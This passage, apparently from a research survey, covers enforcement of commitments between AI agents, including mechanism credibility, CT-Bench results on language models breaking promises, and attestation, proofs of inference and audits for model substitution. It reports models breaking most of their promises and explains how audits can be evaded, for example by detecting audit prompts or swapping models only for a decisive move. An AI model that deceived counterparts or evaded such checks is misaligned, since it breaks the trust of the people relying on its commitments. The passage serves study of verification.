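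A penalty too small to deter the override can leave both players worse off than having no commitment. Both attempt the override and sometimes incur the penalty *F*, so each expects a payoff of 1 + *q*(1 − *F*). When *q* is 0.4, a penalty of 1.5 is needed to deter them. With a penalty of 1, each player expects 1, the same as without any commitment. With a penalty of 1.2, each would expect 0.92 and would do better to submit a program that defects.

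The required reliability also depends on the stakes. If a successful override gained an extra 100 instead of 1, and a blocked one still lost only 1, the guarantor would have to stop at least 99 attempts in 100.

Suppose a contract requires a player who defects against a cooperator to pay damages of *t*, and the guarantor collects them with probability *q*. The expected transfer *qt* then replaces the certain transfer *t* in the earlier comparison, so cooperation is at least as good as defection, whatever the other player does, if *qt* ≥ 1. The transfer of 1.5 in the earlier contract is large enough if the guarantor collects it at least two-thirds of the time. If the guarantor collects half the time, the damages must be at least 2, and if it collects one time in ten, at least 10.

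The two conditions have the same form. The condition for overrides is equivalent to *q*(1 + *F*) ≥ 1, because Row both misses the extra 1 and incurs the penalty *F* when an attempt is blocked. A defector who pays damages keeps the extra 1, so *t* has to cover it.

Higher damages make up for unreliable collection only if the defector can pay them. If the guarantor can take only what the player earns in the game, a player who has just taken 3 can pay at most 3, and *q* must be at least one third. Both calculations also assume that the player cannot predict when enforcement will fail. A player who can predict this will cheat on exactly those occasions, however rare they are.

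### Guarantors with interests of their own

A guarantor may also fail to carry out a commitment because it profits from not doing so. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions and similar institutions, has mostly studied cheating by participants. Its standard results guarantee that no participant gains by misreporting its preferences, but *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) notes that they do not cover the conduct of whoever runs the mechanism.

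In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study auctioneers who can break the rules without bidders detecting it. One of their examples is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder offers $100, wins and receives a bill for $99. The bidder cannot tell whether someone else bid $99 or the next bid was $60 and the auctioneer made up the higher one. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer's account of charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot. The customer had mailed in his bids and trusted the firm.

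They call a departure from the announced rules *safe* if everything each participant observes could also have happened under the rules. A mechanism is *credible* if the person running it prefers following the rules to every safe deviation. A second-price auction is not credible, but a sealed-bid first-price auction is, because the winner pays its own bid and would notice any other charge. An ascending auction with a suitable reserve price is also credible, because an auctioneer who invents rival bids risks driving away the real bidder.

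Akbarpour and Li call any mediator who runs a mechanism an "auctioneer". One of their examples is a middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer and takes a 10% commission. The middleman can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference without either side noticing.

Their test gives a mixed result for the mediated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Suppose both delegate, and each sees the final actions but not whether the other delegated. If Row bribes the mediator to defect for Row while cooperating for Column, Column will know that the mediator cheated, because the rule never has it cooperate for one player while the other defects. But if the mediator defects for both, each player sees exactly what it would have seen if the other had stayed out and defected. A mediator that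 profits from conflict, as a lawyer paid by the hour might, could therefore cheat both clients without either being able to tell.

Lotteries give a mediator more opportunities to cheat. In the game where two players can fight or relinquish a prize worth 10, a mediator might promise to toss a coin to decide who relinquishes. If the mediator favours the trend-setter without tossing, the copier gets 0 instead of an expected 5 and cannot distinguish this from bad luck. The players can replace the coin by each choosing a number, but someone still has to hold the first number until the second arrives and report both truthfully. Kalai and colleagues mention a cryptographic substitute for this trusted holder. Each player openly submits a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can work out which, but the player can later prove it by revealing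 the factors. The lottery's result depends on whether both players chose the same number of factors.

Cryptography can bind an auctioneer in a similar way. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes a two-round auction that maximizes revenue, gives bidders no reason to misstate their valuations and is credible, provided that those valuations follow a suitable distribution. Akbarpour and Li had shown that no auction in which each bidder acts only once and only the winner pays can do all three. The 2023 paper also considers auctions in which any buyer can broadcast a message to all the others, which limits the auctioneer's ability to tell different bidders different things. It cites the US Justice Department's 2023 suit against Google as an example of the underlying problem. According to the paper, the suit accuses Google of manipulating advertising auctions that it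 ran. These cryptographic techniques can prove what each participant submitted, but they can't make a player who loses a lottery give up the prize.

Credibility is also a fairly weak requirement, because Akbarpour and Li allow only deviations that no participant can detect, and so assume that something else deters open cheating. In a game played once, a mediator that has taken Row's bribe may not care that Column knows. Bribery also limits how far high damages can make up for unreliable collection, because a defector that owes damages of 10 would pay the guarantor up to 10 not to collect them. The victim would pay as much to have them collected, but only if it knew about the bribe.

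Honest guarantors can have trouble carrying out a punishment too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on behalf of a lone delegator is also the best move for that delegator, so a mediator loyal to its clients has no reason to break the rule. The Pareto mediator paper gives an example where loyalty and punishment conflict. Several people book restaurants at the same time, and if too many choose the same one, some of them go without dinner. A punishing mediator sends everyone who delegated to the restaurant chosen by the one person who did not. This harms the deviator most, but many of the mediator's own clients go hungry as well. A mediator that cared about its clients would prefer not to punish the deviator, and the threat would do little to deter a deviator who expected this.

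Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose mediation for AI agents that different stakeholders design to serve their own interests. They argue that competition between such designs can leave everyone worse off. The mediator is meant to promote social welfare, but its operator would need a reason to keep to that aim when another would benefit them more.

### CT-Bench

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement using language models. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board. The players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner and try to reach the opposite one. Moving onto a square costs a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the few green squares. A player who reaches the goal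 scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and otherwise scores nothing. The highest possible combined score is 140.

The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone and Blue cannot. The prompts told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit.

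In the version of the game that bears most on commitment, players cannot hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to supply the chips for some of each other's later moves. When the time comes, the player who made the promise decides whether to keep it. A player who has already received help may have no further use for its partner, so it is tempted to break its promise, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wyse and colleagues counted a promise as broken if the player did not provide the chip, whether it refused or had run out.

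They then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- In a *code-enforced tile contract*, the players list the squares they will pay for. Software transfers the chip whenever the other player moves onto a listed square. A player who owes a chip and has none left immediately gets a score of zero.
- In a *judge-interpreted tile contract*, the players bargain over the same terms, but the only record is their conversation. Another language model, Qwen-3-235B, reads it at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. If it does, the software transfers the chip.
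- In a *points contract*, each player can promise the other up to 20 points from its own score if it reaches the goal. Software makes the transfer at the end of the game.

The tile contracts work like commitment devices because the promised action happens without any further decision by the player who promised it. The points contract works like a formal contract because it changes payoffs but leaves players free to break their other promises.

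Each of six models played against a copy of itself. The second column of the table gives the share of promises the models broke when no contract was available. The remaining columns give the share of games, across all 80 boards, in which both players reached the goal.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish: no contract | Both finish: code-enforced tiles | Both finish: judge-interpreted tiles | Both finish: points |
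|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1% | 82% | 86% | 65% | 80% |
| **Llama Maverick** | 13% | 95% | 94% | 62% | 99% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 23% | 43% | 76% | 55% | 46% |
| **Qwen-3-235B** | 39% | 44% | 80% | 65% | 49% |
| **Llama Scout** | 53% | 71% | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| **Qwen-3-30B** | 94% | 26% | 68% | 29% | 28% |
| **Average** | 32% | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each condition. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, its result under judge-interpreted contracts shifted by ten percentage points.

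Code-enforced tile contracts raised the average from 60% to 79%. Almost all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had finished together least often. The contracts barely changed how often players broke ordinary promises, which they could still make about squares the contract left out. They broke 29% of these, compared with 32% before. Qwen-3-30B still broke 94% of its promises, but its games were more than twice as likely to end well. Players made 38% fewer ordinary promises, so code enforcement helped mainly by reducing how much they had to rely on each other's promises.

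Code-enforced tile contracts helped the weaker player most. On the boards where only Blue needed help, Blue's average score rose by 68% with a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. Both players did better than they could have alone in only 6% of these games with a contract, and in none without one.

Judge-interpreted contracts did worse than code-enforced ones, and on boards where each player needed the other, they did worse than no contract. Both players finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with code enforcement. The judge's mistakes do not seem to explain this. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved as covered by a contract and found three errors, all cases where it had confused a square with a nearby one. But the check did not cover moves that the judge wrongly refused, which are the errors that would lower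 *q*, the probability that a promised transfer takes place.

Wyse and colleagues trace the difference to how the players behaved after signing. The players needed four chips from each other in total, and both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, so they still had to exchange some promises. They proposed 1.4 such exchanges per game under judge-interpreted contracts, compared with 3.0 under code. They also gave the existing contract as their reason for 94% of refusals, compared with 74% under code. They seem to have treated a loosely worded agreement as covering more than it did.

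Points contracts barely changed the results. They reward a player for its partner's success but do not penalise it for breaking any particular promise, and the reward is sometimes too small or goes to the wrong player. On boards where one side needed no help, 39% of the contracts gave points to only one player. The contracts did have some effect on the players most tempted to break promises, those who control the last squares before the goal and can secure their own route and then abandon their partner. These players broke 21% of their promises under points contracts, compared with 30% without a contract.

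Games between copies of one model cannot show what happens when an honest player meets a dishonest one. In a smaller experiment on the 20 boards where each player needed the other, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points in those games and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With tile contracts enforced by code, the averages rose to 65.2 for Qwen and 48.5 for GPT-4.1, which no longer depended on Qwen to keep its promises.

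With Claude Haiku 4.5 as GPT-4.1's partner, by contrast, code-enforced contracts lowered the two models' combined score. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 81 of its 109. Without a contract, they scored 130 points out of a possible 140 when GPT-4.1 moved first and 133.5 when Haiku did. With a contract, they scored about 120 in both cases. Almost all of the loss fell on GPT-4.1, the less reliable partner, whose score dropped from about 70 to about 60. A binding contract can do more harm than good when a partner would keep its word anyway, perhaps because the contract fixes a route before either player has moved.

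All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain or keep promises differently. The more important limit is that the experimenters supplied the enforcement. Software transferred every chip that a code-enforced contract required, as if *q* were 1, and any player who could not deliver received the heaviest penalty in the game. The judge had no stake in the result and could not take a bribe. The models could refuse a contract or break an ordinary promise, but they could not interfere with the program that moved the chips. Wyse and colleagues list variations in enforcement and in the penalties for defection as questions for later work.

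## Courts, platforms, blockchains and secure hardware as guarantors for AI agents

Outside an experiment such as CT-Bench, companies that let AI agents make deals for them have to find their own guarantor. Suppose the agents of two companies, Row and Column, have agreed to exchange datasets. The exchange has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each company would most like to receive the other's data without sending its own. Courts, payment platforms, blockchains and secure hardware control different parts of such a deal.

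### Courts

A court can enforce a promise only against someone who can own property and answer a lawsuit. Current law lets AI agents do neither and attributes their agreements to the people or companies that use them. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. So if Row's agent promises Row's data, Row has made the promise. Wyse and colleagues point out that anyone can start and terminate AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that would give it a reason to keep its word. A court can still reach the assets of the company behind it.

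A Canadian tribunal applied the same idea to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract.

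Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where the trading firm B2C2 used a program to post prices. In April 2017, a fault on the exchange led B2C2's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. It argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had known this. The court looked for that knowledge in the person who wrote B2C2's program, found none, and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. This reasoning relied on the program being deterministic, which makes the programmer's intentions a reasonable guide to what the program does. It is less clear whose knowledge would count if a language model had made the trade.

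A court makes Row pay after it withholds its data rather than preventing it from doing so, and in Quoine's case the appeal judgment came almost three years after the trades. Courts usually set damages at the victim's loss, which is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma because Column gets 0 instead of 2. By the condition in the previous section, damages of 2 deter Row only if the court collects them at least half the time. Column has to identify the company behind the agent, prove what the agents agreed and find assets within the court's reach, and a small loss may not be worth a lawsuit. The companies can't make up for this by writing higher damages into the agreement, because common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above any reasonable estimate of the loss. Courts also refuse to enforce some cooperative agreements altogether, such as price-fixing between competitors.

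### Payment platforms and escrow

Quoine could reverse the trades without suing anyone because it held its customers' coins. Such control makes a platform a fast guarantor but also lets it break its own rules. The agent-payment protocols of 2025 and 2026 give platforms signed instructions to follow, and some add escrow.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) uses signed records called *mandates*. If the user is present, the merchant and the user both sign a cart that lists the items and the price. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, the user signs an intent mandate, which might allow two concert tickets for up to $200. A further mandate shows the card network and the user's bank that an agent took part. Changing a signed record invalidates the signature, so an agent that agrees to a higher price has no valid authorisation for it.

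The mandates limit what the agent can spend, but they do not make the merchant deliver, and the agent can still choose badly within its limits. In a dispute, the mandates serve as evidence, but the parties must trust the card network or a court to settle it. An authorisation is also weaker than a commitment, because it allows the agent to pay but does not oblige it to.

x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets an agent pay for a web resource in digital currency. The server answers a request by stating its price, the agent signs an authorisation that fixes the amount and the recipient, and an intermediary checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain. The intermediary can't redirect the money because the recipient is fixed, but the basic payment scheme offers no refund if the server sends useless data.

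Escrow holds the client's payment until someone approves the work, so the client cannot accept the work and then refuse to pay. ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain from 2026, gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client deposits the payment, the provider submits the work, and the evaluator decides whether the deposit goes to the provider or back to the client. If the job expires first, the client gets a refund. Both sides depend on the evaluator, who could take a bribe from either.

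A platform can bind Row and Column more tightly if it holds the datasets themselves. Each company uploads its data, and the platform releases the two datasets once it has received both. Row then cannot take Column's data and withhold its own. Both companies still have to trust the platform to check that the files contain what the agents promised, and not to sell copies.

### Blockchains

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold digital assets and pay them out by fixed rules. Many independent computers run the program and agree on the result, so no single operator can alter a payment. Once a company has deposited coins in such a program, it can no longer decide whether to pay.

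Row and Column could replace the court with a program that holds a deposit of 1.5 from each company and gives a defector's deposit to the other. The transfers are the same as in the earlier contract, but neither company can avoid paying by hiding its assets.

The program can check transfers on its own chain, but it needs an *oracle*, a data feed that reports outside events, to check whether Row emailed a dataset. A calculation with the same payoffs, again not from the literature, shows how accurate the oracle has to be. Suppose it misreports each company's action with probability *e*. Defecting raises the chance that Row loses its deposit from *e* to 1 − *e*, so defection costs Row an extra 1.5(1 − 2*e*) on average, whatever Column does. This has to be at least 1, Row's gain from defecting, to deter Row, so the oracle can be wrong at most one time in six. Larger deposits allow for more errors,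 but no deposit is large enough if the oracle is wrong half the time, because its reports then contain no information.

An oracle can also give the program data that is accurate but misleading. In October 2022, a trader drove up the market price of a token he had pledged as collateral on the lending platform Mango Markets. The platform's oracle passed on the inflated price, and he borrowed about $110 million against the token.

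Even on the chain, a smart contract executes its code, which may not do what the parties intended. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to a revised version of the chain in which the attacker no longer had the money. The parties to a smart contract therefore have to trust its programmers, anyone with the power to update it, the oracle, and the community that runs the chain.

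### Secure hardware

Courts and deposits work by making an agent's owner pay, whereas secure hardware constrains the agent's program. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it while it runs. Attestation lets an outsider check which program that is:

1. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes.
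2. The chip signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already inspected.

For an AI agent, the attestation also has to cover the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that this requires open-source server software and some way of distributing the correct hashes. They measured how much an enclave slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Speed fell 15% with one request at a time, from 117 to 99 tokens (pieces of text) per second, and less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64.

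According to Cai and colleagues, attestation replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that users rely on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists published attacks on enclaves that exploit cache timing, speculative execution and memory access patterns.

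Row may also own the machine and have physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between processor and memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations. With such a key, Row could show Column a valid signature for a program Row was not running.

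Even an enclave that works perfectly controls only what passes through it. If Row's agent runs in an enclave and decides to share data that sits on another server, Row's staff can refuse to send it. If Row instead loads the data into the enclave and lets the agent release it, Row could then stop the delivery only by unplugging the machine, which attestation does not prevent. Promises not to do something are harder to secure. If an attested agent promises not to undercut a rival's price, its owner can still undercut the rival with a second agent running on an ordinary computer.

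### Hardware that makes an agent forget

Schlegel and Sun propose using enclaves so that an agent can credibly promise to forget something. They model forgetting as taking a pill that erases chosen memories. They start with a game in which players remember everything they have seen and done, then give a player the option of taking the pill. The pill does not change the payoffs, the player can't later recover what it has forgotten, and the other players see that it has taken the pill.

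One of their examples is a seller who meets the same customer on two days. The customer would pay up to some amount between 0 and 1, the same on both days, and to the seller every amount in that range is equally likely. If the customer buys on the first day, a seller who remembers this will raise the price on the second. The customer anticipates the increase and is more reluctant to buy. In equilibrium, the seller charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Only customers willing to pay at least 0.6 buy on the first day, so the seller's expected revenue is

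0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If the seller forgets the customer, it charges 0.5 on both days, sells half the time, and earns 0.5 in total on average. Forgetting works as a commitment not to use the first sale against the customer.

*Conditional Recall* contains a formal definition and a series of such examples, but no general theorem about when forgetting helps. It also assumes that an enclave can enforce the forgetting, so it proves nothing about secure hardware. That assumption is demanding, because the seller in the example has a reason to keep a secret record outside the enclave. If the customer believes the seller has forgotten, the seller can again charge 0.5 on the first day, then on the second day charge 0.5 to a customer who bought and 0.25 to one who refused. By a further calculation, this raises expected revenue to about 0.56.

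Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that computational agents could keep hidden copies of information unless technology prevents it. An enclave can delete its own copy, but not one that the seller made before the information went in. An agent can therefore credibly forget information only if it arrived encrypted and the agent's owner never had access to a readable copy outside the enclave.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

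A cryptographic proof of inference lets users check a model's output without trusting the chip that ran the model. The provider first publishes a short value that commits it to one set of weights. It then proves that an output *y* satisfies *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the model's computation, *W* the weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed used to choose each next token. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

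If Row could pick the seed, it could get around its commitment by rerunning its agent until the agent defected, then submitting a valid proof of that run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

These proofs have become much faster to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by Llama 2 7B. Solberg's prover handles Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, and takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU. Generating its proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. However, the proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model.

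FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. According to Solberg, one GPU can process about 111 tokens per second in texts of 1,024 tokens, though by default each proof checks only the token that follows the text. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as processing a prompt in an ordinary deployment.

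Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because rounding on ordinary servers varies with the hardware and workload. The provider must therefore serve the integer version, which can behave differently from the original. In one of Solberg's tests, the two versions produced the same next token at 86.3% of positions.

Checking only part of the computation requires less work. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole computation and then reveals one path through it. But its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, although in a single run.

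Song's system checks random samples of an ordinary server's work, but at the default setting a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. This tolerance may be acceptable for a long report, but an agent's decision to cooperate or defect can depend on a single token, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

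The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the information the model receives from external tools is true. If Row gives its agent a forged message that Column has defected and the agent retaliates, Row can still produce a valid proof that the agent's response came from its weights. Row can also withhold the data after proving that its agent decided to share it.

### Checking which model a provider serves

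A customer whose provider offers neither attestation nor proofs has to judge the model by its answers. If Row's agent runs on a provider's servers, the provider might save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. It might also *quantise* the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Row would then have deployed a different decision-maker from the one Row committed to, perhaps without knowing it.

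*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with known fingerprints, and another 3 deviated substantially from the official model. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's fingerprint is evidence of substitution but not proof.

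Smaller changes are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish full-precision models from quantised versions, but the classifiers were only 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing. They also used a statistical test that compares the distribution of a provider's answers with that of a genuine copy of the model. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

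*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests an API by comparing each of its answers with 100 answers from a genuine copy of the model. Averaged over substitution rates from zero to 100%, the test detected 4-bit versions of three models between 39% and 64% of the time, but 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time. It uses ordinary-looking prompts because a dishonest provider that recognised an audit could answer it with the genuine model.

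Honest providers also differ, for example in how much randomness they use. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusts for such differences and then counts the answers that remain unusual for the claimed model. With 200 requests and one answer in ten from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Across 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

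*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) got much better results by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed. A genuine copy of the model then reproduces more than 98% of the provider's tokens, and 300 tokens are enough to distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. The auditor needs the model's weights to run that copy, as with *API-TAIL* and the test by Zhu and colleagues, so outside customers can't use these methods on closed models.

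A contract could impose a fine for failing an audit. In its weakest result for a main test model, *API-TAIL* detected 10% model substitution 33% of the time, so the fine would have to be about three times what the provider saved to deter it. But audits detect patterns across many answers, so in a game played once, a provider or owner who switches models only for the decisive move would probably pass.

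### Which model each guarantor fits

| Guarantor | Closest model | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Courts** | Contract models | They leave actions free and compel a transfer. | Collection is slow and uncertain. |
| **Payment platforms and escrow** | Mediated games | They act for those who hand over money or goods. | The operator or evaluator can break the rules. |
| **Blockchains** | Program games | Public code runs, and its output moves the assets. | The output does not control anything off the chain. |
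| **Secure hardware** | Commitment-device games | Devices can recognise each other by attestation. | The owner can act without the device. |

Blockchains fit program games only when the actions take place on the chain, such as payments or trades in digital assets. When Row and Column exchange data by other means, a smart contract can only redistribute their deposits, so the arrangement is closer to a contract model with an oracle in place of a judge.

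Secure hardware could also run a program game if each side can read the other's code. For a language model, a hash identifies the weights but doesn't show how the model will behave. The other side recognises the agent as a known type, much as one lawyer recognises another in the divorce example.

Proofs of inference and audits don't meet any model's enforcement assumption, because neither makes an action or payment happen. They can supply evidence to a guarantor that enforces the commitment. For instance, a smart contract holding Row's deposit could require a proof that Row's agent ran the agreed model, but it would still need an oracle to report whether Row had sent the data.

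## What each side can see of the other's commitment

An enforced commitment is useful only if the other side knows about it. What Column has to learn about Row's commitment depends on the model. In a program game, Column's program reads the text of Row's program. In a device game, Column's device needs only information about how Row's device will behave, as when one lawyer recognises another's type. In other cases, such as Schelling's house sale, Column already knows what Row proposes to do and needs to learn that Row is committed to it.

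Column can know one of these things without knowing the others. Column might read every line of Row's program and still not be able to tell what it will do, or might predict its output correctly without knowing whether Row has to act on it.

### Why matching text is brittle

The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects even against a harmless rewording of its code. It has to treat every difference as harmful because it can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

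Analysing the opponent's code instead of comparing it has proved hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The analysis worked so poorly that the top three finishers were programs that ignored the code and played at random.

### Programs that run each other

A direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But if Row's program runs Column's, and Column's program decides by running Row's, neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids this endless regress with a small random chance of stopping:

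> With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

The later paper *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) calls this program *ε-grounded Fair Bot*. Suppose both players submit it with ε = 0.05. Row's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it simulates Column's program, which also cooperates immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates Row's, and so on. The chain ends after 20 programs on average, counting Row's own. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated, so Row's program always cooperates. Column's does too, and each player gets 2.

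Only the opponent's action now matters, no longer the wording of its program. Against a program that always defects, the Fair Bot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects, so the defector's expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. That is 1.1 when ε is 0.05, and it stays below 2 as long as ε is below one half. A smaller ε reduces the defector's payoff but lengthens the chain, which averages 100 programs when ε is 0.01. Oesterheld likens the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

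The method fails with three players because each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, and the simulations multiply without end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. In an example from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 points from one of them and give them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. Player 2 would get 11 by defecting alone, but only 5 if player 3 also defected and player 1 took points from player 2. The threat of this joint punishment could deter player 2. But if player 1's program simulates only player 2 and the result is defection, it can't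 determine whether player 2 defected unprovoked or to punish player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving the programs a shared list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε.
2. If the count is zero, play an opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program on shortened copies of the list, with one number removed from the front, then two, and so on up to the full count.
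4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game and choose the next move.

Removing numbers lowers the count, so every simulation has fewer steps left than the program that started it, and the process ends. A simulated program receives an ordinary list and can't detect that it is being simulated, just as a player in a repeated game that stops at random can't tell which round is the last.

With a shared list of random numbers, programs that simulate each other can support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that without the list, simulation cannot produce all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem, where programs compare each other's text and so need no shared randomness. Responding to a program's behaviour instead of its text makes cooperation more robust, but it can rule out some equilibria.

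### Programs that search for proofs

A program can also predict its opponent without running it, by looking for a mathematical proof of what it will do. With five co-authors, Barasz (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a general framework for agents of this kind. Critch, Dennis and Russell studied a version with a limit on the length of the proof, which they call DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

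> Search all proofs of up to *k* symbols for one showing that the opponent cooperates with this program. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The program searches a finite number of proofs, so the search always ends. It cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

DupocBot can also cooperate with its own copy, though this is less obvious because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The code shows that if X has a short enough proof, the search will find it and the program will cooperate, which makes X true. This reasoning can be written as a proof in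 the system, so the system can prove X. Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works with a length limit if *k* is large enough.

Similar-looking programs can behave very differently. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. This follows from Löb's theorem, which implies that each finds a proof that the other defects. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect". The swap turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long one, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot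 never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects.

Proof search can also fail to identify a cooperator. Some programs cooperate only because their own search for a proof finds nothing. To confirm that such a program will cooperate, another program must prove that no short proof exists, and that proof may itself be too long to find. Whether DupocBot cooperates with one such program depends on an open problem in logic.

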